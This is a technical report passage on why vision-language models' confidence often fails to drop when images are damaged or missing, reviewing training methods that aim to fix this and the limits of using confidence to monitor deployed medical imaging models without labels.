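Near the balance point, the leading answer switched between the two inputs from layer to layer. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, the later version, places this switching in the middle and late layers. It also reports that fine-tuning on these close cases, but not on easy ones, changed a model's preference in a way that carried over to new cases.

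A weakness of the formula is that it ignores the overall level of uncertainty. Entropies of 0.02 and 0.06 give the same result as 0.4 and 1.2, although the model is nearly certain of both answers in the first case and unsure of both in the second. The preference also isn't completely fixed, since the balance points moved slightly towards zero when total uncertainty was high.

### Which explanations can hold together

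Relative uncertainty fits well with the training explanations, because training determines how certain a model is about each input. The robot results illustrate this, although nobody has measured balance points for these controllers. In the Goal scenes, the layout leaves ten possible tasks, so the controller should follow the clear instruction. In the Object scenes, the layout and the instruction each point to a single task, so a preference for the image would determine which task the controller does. On this account, π0.5 would be close to its balance point in the Object scenes, where it did each of the two tasks about equally often.

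The early and late explanations can also both be true. Early attention could limit how much image information reaches the rest of the model, while late heads determine whether the answer follows the image or stored knowledge. But they are competing explanations for a particular error, and switching off the late heads can help distinguish them. If this changes a wrong "yellow" to the correct "blue", the image information had got through. If the answer stays yellow or becomes a random color, the problem probably arose earlier.

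The strongest claim, that models perceive images correctly and fail only in the final choice, does not hold in general. It fits the recolored objects, where probes find the color in nearly every case, but it fits the soccer example poorly, because models often fail questions about the picture before they reach the final choice. A remedy that only strengthens the image's influence at the end would probably help with the recolored objects but do little for the soccer example.

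## Confidence that does not respond to the image

A model that relies too heavily on one input will make mistakes. Users could still treat a drop in its confidence as a warning if confidence fell whenever the image was unclear or missing, but often it barely falls. Misplaced confidence is high confidence that does not depend on the evidence the answer should be based on.

This differs from ordinary overconfidence, in which a model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Suppose two models each answer questions about 100 sharp X-rays and 100 blurred ones.

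| | Confidence, sharp | Accuracy, sharp | Confidence, blurred | Accuracy, blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Model A is overconfident by 0.10 throughout, but its confidence falls along with its accuracy, so subtracting 0.10 from its confidence would correct the overconfidence. Model B's confidence is 0.80 whether or not the X-ray is readable. Its accuracy over the 200 cases is also 0.80, so its ECE is zero, but no rescaling can make its confidence distinguish readable images from unreadable ones. If the scanner starts to produce mostly blurred images, Model B will no longer be calibrated.

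To find misplaced confidence, an experiment must change the image and compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy, because steady confidence is a fault only where accuracy falls. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested models on standard benchmarks after blacking out part of each image or mixing it with noise. Accuracy dropped to near chance when the models had no image, but it fell surprisingly little when the images were heavily damaged. A model that still answers correctly from a damaged image has little reason to become less confident.

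### Damaging the image

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (multimodal large language models), Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the part of the image that held the key evidence. Accuracy dropped sharply while average confidence stayed almost level. They also tested two models on images damaged in several ways and found that the distributions of confidence overlapped.

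When Ferdous severely darkened food photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 97% to 42% for SmolVLM, another small model, but confidence barely changed. Token probability separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones well on blurred photographs, but no better than chance on darkened ones.

The pattern also appeared in earlier commercial models. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images degraded by noise, blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. On 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly and stated confidence stayed fairly stable. On 29 deliberately hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly as severity increased.

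In one example, GPT-4V was asked what is on the sheep in a photograph. With the clean photograph, it correctly answered that there was a tag on the sheep's ear, with 95% confidence. At the second level of noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. In another example, though, Claude's answers got worse as blur increased on a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, and its confidence fell to as low as 60%.

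The samples are small, and the averages exclude refusals, for which Borszukovszki and colleagues recorded neither an answer nor a confidence. Declining to answer is the right response to an unreadable image, so this exclusion probably makes the models look less sensitive to image damage than they were. GPT-4V refused most often on the hard questions and also had the lowest calibration error.

A third task, counting objects in 13 difficult photographs, shows ordinary overconfidence instead. The models had to give a 95% confidence interval for each count, but usually fewer than 25% of the intervals contained the true number. This was true even for undamaged photographs, and adding damage made no consistent difference.

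Averages can hide erratic changes in confidence in individual cases. Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, removed the relevant evidence from images in five steps and checked whether confidence fell each time. The violation rate was 43.6%, not far below the 50% expected from a score that moves at random, and 92.0% of the sequences had at least one violation. Some violations may be justified, because removing an image that conflicts with the text can rightly raise confidence.

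*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) illustrates the worst outcome with six images in which objects or colors are plainly visible. Three models answered questions about these images wrongly with confidence above 0.99, and removing the relevant region changed almost nothing. The researchers selected the images as examples, so the six cases don't indicate how common such errors are. A confidence threshold could not catch these errors, because they are among the answers in which the models are most confident.

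### Reading the confidence score

Du and colleagues also measured the insensitivity on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with images. Noise lowered the confidence score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.32. That is not a drop of 32 percentage points, because the score is not a probability. At each of the $T$ tokens in a response, it averages the negative log-probabilities of the $k$ most likely candidates, and then it averages over the response:

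$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{t,i}\right)$$

Du and colleagues say that a lower value means a sharper distribution and therefore more certainty. This is true if $k$ is 1, but when the formula averages over several candidates, a sharper distribution gives a higher value. If nearly all the probability is on one token, the others have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms, which raises the average. The table shows this for a single token with five candidates.

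| Top candidate | Each of the other four | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.69 |
| 0.94 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 3.37 |
| 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The formula comes from DeepConf, a method for choosing among several attempts at a problem. Two later papers that use it, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treat a higher score as greater confidence. The rest of Du and colleagues' work does the same, including their training reward and table of confidence drops. The remark is therefore probably a slip in the text. Code that followed it would have rewarded the model for being unsure of its correct answers.

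Going from the first row of the table to the second lowers the score by 0.32, the same as the drop under noise, but the top candidate's probability falls only from 0.96 to 0.94. The starting point and the choice of five candidates are illustrative. The real score also averages over every word of the reasoning, so it can change while certainty about the final answer stays the same.

### Training on clean and noised images

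One remedy is to train the model to be less confident about damaged images. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each training image a target confidence and added noise to match. The noise increased evenly from none at a target of 100% to the maximum at 0%. They added it only to the object in question, such as a steak on a plate. Noise over the whole image did not improve calibration.

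On the hardest part of POPE, where models must say whether a named object is in a photograph, this training lowered ECE from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2. A weakness is that the target confidence depends on the amount of noise, whereas the right confidence depends on how often the model is correct. If a model still recognizes the steak every time at half the maximum noise, a target of 50% teaches it to be underconfident.

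Du and colleagues replace fixed targets with a reward, in a method they call confidence-driven reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. They select 1,936 questions from six benchmarks and make a noised copy of each image. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, supplies a map of the important regions, and the noise goes there. The map is computed from the image alone, so it may miss the region that the question is about.
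2. For each question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produces four pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the clean image and one from the noised copy.
3. Each clean-image answer earns a reward for being right, a reward for following the format and a confidence reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each answer's total reward with the average for that question, and makes the better answers more likely in future.

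The confidence reward has two terms:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = \alpha\tanh\bigl(\beta\,(C - C')\bigr) + (2r-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence with the clean image and $C'$ the confidence with the noised one. The first term grows as the gap between them widens, but levels off for large gaps. The second term adds the normalized confidence $C_{\text{norm}}$ when the answer is right ($r = 1$) and subtracts it when the answer is wrong ($r = 0$).

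After training, confidence on MathVision fell much more when Du and colleagues altered the image.

| Change to the image | Change in confidence before training | Change in confidence after training | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 64.57 | 62.24 |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 66.19 | 63.75 |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 | 66.19 | 65.05 |
| New viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 64.99 | 64.18 |
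| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 65.41 | 63.07 |

In the illustration above, a drop of 1.39 lowers the top candidate from 0.96 to 0.76, so the model has become noticeably more sensitive. This sensitivity may not all be useful. A new viewpoint may still show the necessary information, and confidence should not then fall by 1.29.

The model also remains badly calibrated, with an ECE above 62 percentage points in every row. The second term of the reward may be part of the reason, because it encourages extreme confidence values. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the term's expected value is 0.6 times the confidence minus 0.4 times the confidence, or 0.2 times the confidence. This is highest when the model gives the highest possible confidence, whereas a calibrated model would give 0.6. If the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, the expected value is highest at the lowest possible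 confidence.

Answers from noised images don't contribute to the training updates, so the gap term's reward acts only on answers from clean images. The model can earn this reward by becoming more confident on clean images, which widens the gap without making the model less confident on noised ones. The table reports only differences in confidence, so it cannot rule this out.

A rough calculation suggests that confidence on clean images did not fall after training. The model answered 23.0% of MathVision questions correctly before training and 26.4% after. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus the ECE, which is about 88% before training and 89% after.

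### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A single confidence score also cannot tell a user whether a model misread the image or reasoned badly about what it had read correctly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to rate the two parts separately. It writes a description of the image, then its reasoning and its answer, and finally gives a visual confidence $v$ and a reasoning confidence $r$, each from 0 to 10. After rescaling these to lie between 0 and 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

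$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

Suppose a model's confidence is $v = 0.2$ in its reading of a diagram and $r = 0.9$ in its algebra. The ordinary mean is 0.55, while the harmonic mean is 0.36/1.10, or about 0.33. The lower score largely determines the harmonic mean, so high confidence in the algebra cannot make up for low confidence in the reading of the diagram.

Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores. The harmonic mean gave the lowest ECE (0.098), followed by the geometric mean (0.107), the minimum (0.121) and the ordinary mean (0.145). They did not test the product, which would be the natural choice if $v$ were the chance of reading the image correctly and $r$ the chance of reasoning correctly from it. If both are 0.7, the product is 0.49, while the harmonic mean is 0.7.

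The reward for overall confidence, $\Phi$, is minus the squared difference between $\Phi$ and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This avoids the problem with Du and colleagues' reward, because the expected penalty is lowest when confidence matches the chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a confidence of 1.

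Training the visual score is harder, because the data has no labels for whether a description is accurate. Xiao and colleagues estimate this from the model itself. They hide 80% of the image at random and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. They also measure the entropy of those probabilities with the full image. The estimate is high when hiding the image makes a large difference and the model is otherwise sure of its words:

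$$S = \log(\text{change}) - \log(\text{entropy})$$

The method then converts $S$ to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other answers in the same training batch, and the reward penalizes the squared difference between that number and $v$. Xiao and colleagues give accuracy a weight of 1, overall confidence 2 and visual confidence 0.4. If the converted estimate in the example is 0.3, a wrong answer receives a total reward of −0.22 and a right one 0.09. A wrong answer with both confidence scores at 0.9 would receive −1.76.

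This estimate is an imperfect training signal. Gemini 3 Pro judged the accuracy of 1,500 descriptions, and $S$ distinguished the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones with an AUROC of 0.746. The target is also relative, because it comes from comparing answers within a batch. An average description gets a target of about 0.5, even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are accurate.

Still, the results are much better than those of the earlier methods. Across 13 benchmarks, the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098 and its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. Accuracy also rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, and that increase alone would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy. RLCR is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of squared penalty on a single confidence score. It reached 70.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.167.

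Splitting the score accounts for almost none of this improvement. With two scores but no separate training signal for the visual one, ECE was 0.164. Adding only the entropy part of the signal lowered it to 0.119, and adding only the part that compares full and hidden images lowered it to 0.124. Using both gave 0.121, so the image comparison did not improve calibration once entropy was present, but it raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751. Penalizing visually uncertain words more heavily when an answer was worse than average then lowered ECE to 0.098.

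### Questions that need a missing image

Xiao and colleagues tested more directly whether confidence depends on the image by removing the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams and graphs. The table gives the average confidence.

| Model | With image | Without image | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
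| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

Without the images, the untrained model's confidence was higher than the 48.6% accuracy it reached with them. After VL-Calibration, confidence fell by about three quarters when the image was missing. This is good evidence that the trained model's confidence depends on having an image, but weaker evidence that it depends on what the image shows, because a missing image is easy to detect from the input. A blurred diagram, or one from a different problem, would be a harder test.

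*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates why models need to be tested both with and without the image. The models could choose a diagnostic category or "none of the above", which was correct when the mammogram was blank, unrelated or missing. MedGemma kept choosing a category in those cases, with a confidence of about 95 out of 100. A Qwen model chose "none of the above" almost regardless of the image. Its confidence in the right answer was 75 to 100 when there was no usable mammogram, which would have looked excellent if tested alone, but only 2.9 when there was a real one.

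Some confident mistakes remain after VL-Calibration. When Xiao and colleagues reviewed wrong answers with an overall confidence above 0.40, the most common cause was a visual feature that the model had misread or invented, which is the kind of error the visual score should catch.

### Ranking confidence within a question

A model can achieve fairly good calibration by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right, without evaluating its answer to the question at hand. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, address this by comparing answers to the same question. The model answers each question eight times and states its confidence each time. Training penalizes it unless each right answer has a higher confidence than each wrong one, by a margin of at least 0.05:

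$$\max\bigl(0,\ 0.05 - (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr)$$

If a right answer has a confidence of 0.80 and a wrong one has 0.90, the penalty is 0.15. The question is equally hard for both, so knowing that it is hard cannot reduce the penalty.

A second penalty compares a clean image with a damaged copy of severity $s$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ c_{\text{damaged}} - c_{\text{clean}} + m + \alpha s\bigr)$$

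If $m$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, confidence should fall by at least 0.13 at a severity of 0.4. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is only 0.05, so the penalty is 0.08. Unlike Du and colleagues' gap term, this penalty also affects training on the damaged images.

Cui and colleagues trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks with clean and damaged images. The ranking penalty alone mostly improved accuracy, and the image penalty mostly improved calibration. Their table does not include average confidence, but adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate. As with MathVision, the estimate is exact only if confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, and is otherwise too high.

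| Model and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe damage | ECE, clean | ECE, severe damage | Estimated confidence, clean | Estimated confidence, severe damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.323 | 0.340 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both penalties | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.319 | 0.342 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
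| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both penalties | 0.590 | 0.568 | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, ordinary | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, both penalties | 0.552 | 0.533 | 0.303 | 0.320 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

By this estimate, severely damaging the images changed average confidence by at most about one percentage point, even after training that penalized the models for not lowering their confidence. Calibration seems to have improved because the 7B Qwen model became less confident on all images and the other two models became more accurate.

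These benchmarks are also poorly suited to the question. Severe damage lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points in every row, so a calibrated model would have lowered its confidence only slightly. But the image penalty requires confidence to drop further as damage gets more severe, whether or not the model makes more mistakes. This may help explain why stronger damage during training (a severity of 0.6 or more) made calibration worse.

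*SAVOR* (2026) continues this work by rewarding a model for confidence grounded in the image and using that confidence to decide when the model should try to correct itself.

### Whether confidence depends on the model's own reasoning

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* argues, mainly against VL-Calibration, that calibration training can improve the usual measures without making a model evaluate its own work. If the visual score rates the model's description of the image, changing that description should change the score.

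The researchers replaced one part of a response at a time and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence value. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and counted a value up to 0.1 as almost no change. For the 4B model, the table gives the share of comparisons with almost no change, as a range over four mathematics benchmarks.

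| Part replaced | Before VL-Calibration | After VL-Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The large change in the 4B version does not generalize well. In the 8B version, the share for descriptions rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%.

The replacement descriptions also had to be consistent with the image and lead to the same answer. A good model's confidence should stay about the same if the new description is as accurate as the old one. The result for answers is more troubling, because two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right.

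Part of the increase may come from the measurement. The untrained model gives one confidence score, while the trained model gives two, and the researchers average the changes in both. Suppose a new description changes the visual score by 0.18 and correctly leaves the reasoning score alone. The average change is 0.09, which counts as almost no change, whereas a change of 0.18 in the untrained model's single score would have counted as a response.

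A second experiment hid growing portions of the description and reasoning from the models when they gave their confidence, but kept the question, image and answer visible. Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then went back up when the description and reasoning were fully hidden, sometimes above its original level. This suggests that the models don't need their written reasoning to produce high confidence. The dip might have occurred because text full of gaps is an unusual input.

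The third experiment looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the 4B model's responses before VL-Calibration and 57.2% after. Confidence did not fall systematically after the sentence following such a phrase. This is the weakest of the three results, because a model that rechecks a step and finds it correct has reason to become more confident.

### The two trajectory-grounding scores

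The paper calls the description, reasoning and answer together a "trajectory". It turns these experiments into two scores. TGS-self is the average confidence when the model has access to its own description and reasoning, minus the average when they are completely hidden. TGS-pair uses responses written by another model. It is the average confidence in a correct response minus the average in a copy with one error in the description, reasoning or answer.

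| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A model that uses its reasoning perfectly can still have a TGS-self near zero, which the paper interprets as a sign that confidence does not depend on the reasoning. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.70 when its reasoning is hidden. With the reasoning available, confidence rises to 0.90 for right answers and falls to 0.50 for wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the average change is zero, even though confidence now distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Reporting the change separately for right and wrong answers would remove this ambiguity.

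TGS-pair is the better measure because it specifies which response deserves more confidence. All the models score above zero, so all respond to the errors to some extent, but the differences are small. The decrease after VL-Calibration is well within the uncertainty for the 4B model and clearer for the 8B model. Some errors may have been too subtle to expect a large response. The edits to descriptions changed a median of 1.6% of the words, and an independent model given the image identified the faulty description in only 75.5% of pairs.

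The scores were lowest for errors in the description. This is partly reasonable for a model that gives one overall confidence, since the answer in these pairs is still correct. That reason doesn't apply to VL-Calibration, because its visual score is supposed to rate the description itself.

None of these tests changes the image, so they cannot show whether confidence depends on it. A model could sensibly ignore its written description and base its confidence directly on the image. The DynaMath results fit this explanation, because the same training that made confidence less responsive to the description also made confidence fall much further when the image was missing. The results also fit a less favorable explanation, that the model has learned which questions are hard and that it is more likely to be wrong when the image is missing.

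An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the question, description and answer fixed and swapping the image for one that makes the description false. For example, a graph that peaks at 4 could replace one that peaks at 6, while the description still gives the peak as 6. Both images are clear and the question is equally hard with either, so if the visual score fell after the swap, it would have to depend on what the image shows.

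## What calibration can and cannot show a monitor

A hospital that runs an X-ray model usually learns the right answers late or not at all, because someone has to review each case. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade in use, gives this delay and the cost of review as the reason to look for ways to monitor models without labels (known right answers). Confidence is an obvious signal to use, since the model can produce a score for every case with almost no extra computation.

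A monitor can raise an alarm when average confidence drops below its usual level, or send individual low-confidence cases to a person. It can also use confidence scores to estimate the model's accuracy on unlabeled cases. All these uses assume that confidence falls when accuracy does.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy is average confidence. This works if the model is calibrated on the new cases, but models often lose their calibration when the data change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed an alternative called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which recent papers still use as a point of comparison. It has three steps:

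1. Measure the model's accuracy on labeled cases from the original source.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of those cases with higher confidence equals the accuracy.
3. Count the share of new, unlabeled cases above the same threshold. This share is the estimated accuracy.

Six of the ten invented answers in the table near the start of this report were right, and six have confidences above 0.75, so ATC can use 0.75 as its threshold. Suppose ten new answers have confidences of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.79, 0.73, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.51. Four exceed 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 40%, while averaging the confidences gives an estimate of 73%.

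ATC estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did in most of the tests. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, its better variant was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did worse when the new images showed subtypes of the classes that were not in the training data, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled inputs under every kind of change. The same inputs can fit two accounts of what has changed that imply different accuracies. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the change, even if nobody states it.

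Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that makes such estimates for medical images, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. MOVAL calibrates each class separately because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They report that it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by over 50% on segmentation tasks, where a model outlines structures in an image. They designed it mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner protocol. Their models receive only images, so a change in confidence has to come from the image, whereas a vision-language model's confidence can also come from the text.

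### A model whose confidence ignores the image

The case against monitoring a vision-language model through confidence alone rests on three premises:

1. The model's confidence depends only on the text.
2. The new cases have the same mix of texts as the old ones.
3. The monitor receives only the confidence scores.

If all of these are true, the scores have the same distribution before and after any change in the images. Their average and spread, the share below a threshold and the ATC estimate stay the same, apart from random variation between samples. Accuracy can still change, because the right answer depends on the image.

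A faulty scanner can cause such a drop in accuracy if the model's answers depend on the image but its confidence does not. If neither depends on the image, blurring every X-ray doesn't change accuracy. Accuracy then falls only if the right answers change, for example because more patients have a disease that their notes don't mention.

Suppose a model ignores the image and answers "normal" with a confidence of 0.80 for every X-ray. At Hospital A, 80% of the X-rays are normal, so the model's ECE is zero. At Hospital B, the notes look the same but only 50% of the X-rays are normal, so the model's accuracy is 50% while its average confidence is still 0.80.

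The Brier score shows in more detail what has gone wrong. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

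Here $n_k$ of the $n$ answers have confidence $c_k$, $a_k$ is their accuracy, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well confidence separates answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be right, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
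| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.09 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Only the first row is available without labels. Even with labels from Hospital A, the only sign of trouble is the zero resolution, and a model can have nonzero resolution without using the image. Suppose half the notes mention a fever, and 65% of those patients have normal X-rays, compared with 95% of the others. A model that reads only the notes could predict a normal X-ray with confidence 0.65 for patients with a fever and 0.95 for the others. It would be perfectly calibrated, have a resolution of 0.0225 and improve the Brier score to 0.1375.

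A perfectly calibrated model can also have large errors in confidence for particular groups. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this grouping loss and found that it remained substantial in vision and language models even after recalibration. If the X-ray settles the diagnosis, the ideal confidence in "normal" at Hospital A is 1 for healthy patients and 0 for ill ones. A score of 0.80 is therefore 0.20 too low for the 80% of patients who are healthy and 0.80 too high for the 20% who are ill. These errors cancel in the ECE but account for the entire Brier score of 0.16.

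Recalibration at Hospital B would fix only part of the problem. One step in the method of Dang and colleagues shifts all scores until their average matches the measured accuracy, without changing their order. Here it would lower every score from 0.80 to 0.50 and the Brier score from 0.34 to 0.25. But this step requires the accuracy at Hospital B, which the monitor was supposed to estimate. Healthy and ill patients would also still get the same score.

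If a model used the image, its confidence would change with the move to Hospital B, but it could still mislead the monitor. Suppose an X-ray gives the right indication 90% of the time for both healthy and ill patients, and the model combines it with Hospital A's 80% rate of normal X-rays. The model answers "normal" with a confidence of 0.97 when the X-ray looks normal and "abnormal" with a confidence of 0.69 when it does not. At Hospital A, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90. At Hospital B, accuracy is still 0.90, but average confidence falls to 0.83 because more X-rays look abnormal. An alarm triggered by this drop would correctly indicate that the patients had changed but wrongly suggest that the model had become less accurate.

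### Partial dependence on the image

Real models rarely ignore the image completely. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested this by using software to erase lesions from 219 medical images. In a control version of each image, the same software erased an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Nine frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased lesions.

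The models did respond to the erasure, though. They answered that the lesion was absent, or referred the case to a doctor, 27 to 47 percentage points more often when the lesion was erased than when the control area was erased. A model that ignored the image would show no difference.

The erasures were imperfect, which makes the error rates hard to interpret. Two trainee physicians who didn't know which images had been edited reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where their readings suggest that the erasures worked. The frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images.

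Gurram also proves a limit that covers partial dependence. Let $S$ stand for the signals available to a decision rule, such as confidence scores. The gap between how often the rule denies or refers erased lesions and how often it does so for intact ones satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le \mathrm{TV}\bigl(P(S \mid \text{erased}),\ P(S \mid \text{control})\bigr)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Suppose confidence is below 0.7 for 30% of erased images and 20% of control images, and no other way of dividing the scores separates the two groups better. Then no rule that uses only those scores can have a gap above 10 percentage points. If the two distributions are identical, the limit is zero, as in the hospital example.

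Better processing of the same scores cannot replace missing information about the image. Consistent with this, none of the 270 decision rules screened improved the separation. The apparent gains came from denying or referring more cases of every kind.

When average confidence falls much less than accuracy, a monitor can detect the change but still overestimate accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% but average confidence falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 400 cases has a standard error of 0.005, so the drop is easy to detect. But using average confidence to estimate accuracy would give 77%, which is 27 points too high, and a harmless change in how doctors word their notes could cause an equally small drop in confidence.

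In theory, ATC can do better. Garg and colleagues analyzed a simple classifier with one genuine feature and one spurious feature that usually agrees with it. They proved that ATC tracks accuracy as the spurious feature becomes less reliable, as long as the classifier gives the genuine feature some weight. If the image is the genuine feature and the text the spurious one, even a little weight on the image lowers confidence when the two conflict, so the threshold can pick out those cases. With no weight on the image, conflicts and agreements get the same score and ATC fails. ATC also overestimates accuracy when the genuine feature spans a narrower range than before, which is roughly what blur might do to the evidence in an image.

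Tests on vision-language models give mixed results. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) used ATC and similar estimators to choose among 30 open models for questions about whether an object was present. In one test, each image had a sentence pasted onto it denying that a visible object was there. The models that this misled had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images. An alarm might detect that drop, but on the worst mix of questions, the model chosen by confidence had an error rate over 40 percentage points higher than the best model's.

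Those models relied on the wrong part of the image, since the false sentence was part of it, so confidence can mislead a monitor even when it depends on the image. The same kinds of estimator worked well when the misleading cue was the scene, such as a desk that suggests a keyboard that isn't in the photo, and they beat the other methods on three of the four photo collections in that test. Whether confidence is a good guide therefore depends on what misleads the model, which a monitor may not know in advance.

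### Changes that also appear in the text

Even a text-only model's confidence can be informative when the patients change, because the texts often change too. For example, if 90% of the notes at a new hospital mention a fever, the model that has a confidence of 0.65 when the note mentions a fever and 0.95 when it does not will fall in average confidence from 0.80 to 0.68. Its accuracy will also fall to 68%, provided that the notes predict the diagnosis equally well at both hospitals.

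The monitor then gives the right estimate without information from the images. Confidence monitoring therefore still works for changes that leave a trace in the text and don't alter what the text implies, but not for a scanner fault or a disease that the referring doctor didn't suspect.

### Small labeled samples and deliberate corruption

A few labels can reveal a change that no number of unlabeled scores would show. If staff label 20 random cases at Hospital B, about 10 of the model's answers should be right, instead of the 16 expected from its confidence. An alarm that goes off at 12 or fewer right answers would detect a drop to 50% accuracy about 87% of the time. If accuracy were still 80%, it would go off only 3% of the time.

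Labels also allow calibration checks by subgroup, but the result depends on how the groups are chosen. A model that reads only the notes can be perfectly calibrated both for patients with a fever and for patients without one. Grouping by something visible only in the X-ray, such as a shadow on the lung, would show that the model is highly confident in "normal" for patients with the shadow, when that answer is usually wrong for them. Grouping by the final diagnosis would be an unfair test, because even an ideal model is sometimes unsure and would look miscalibrated once the groups separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

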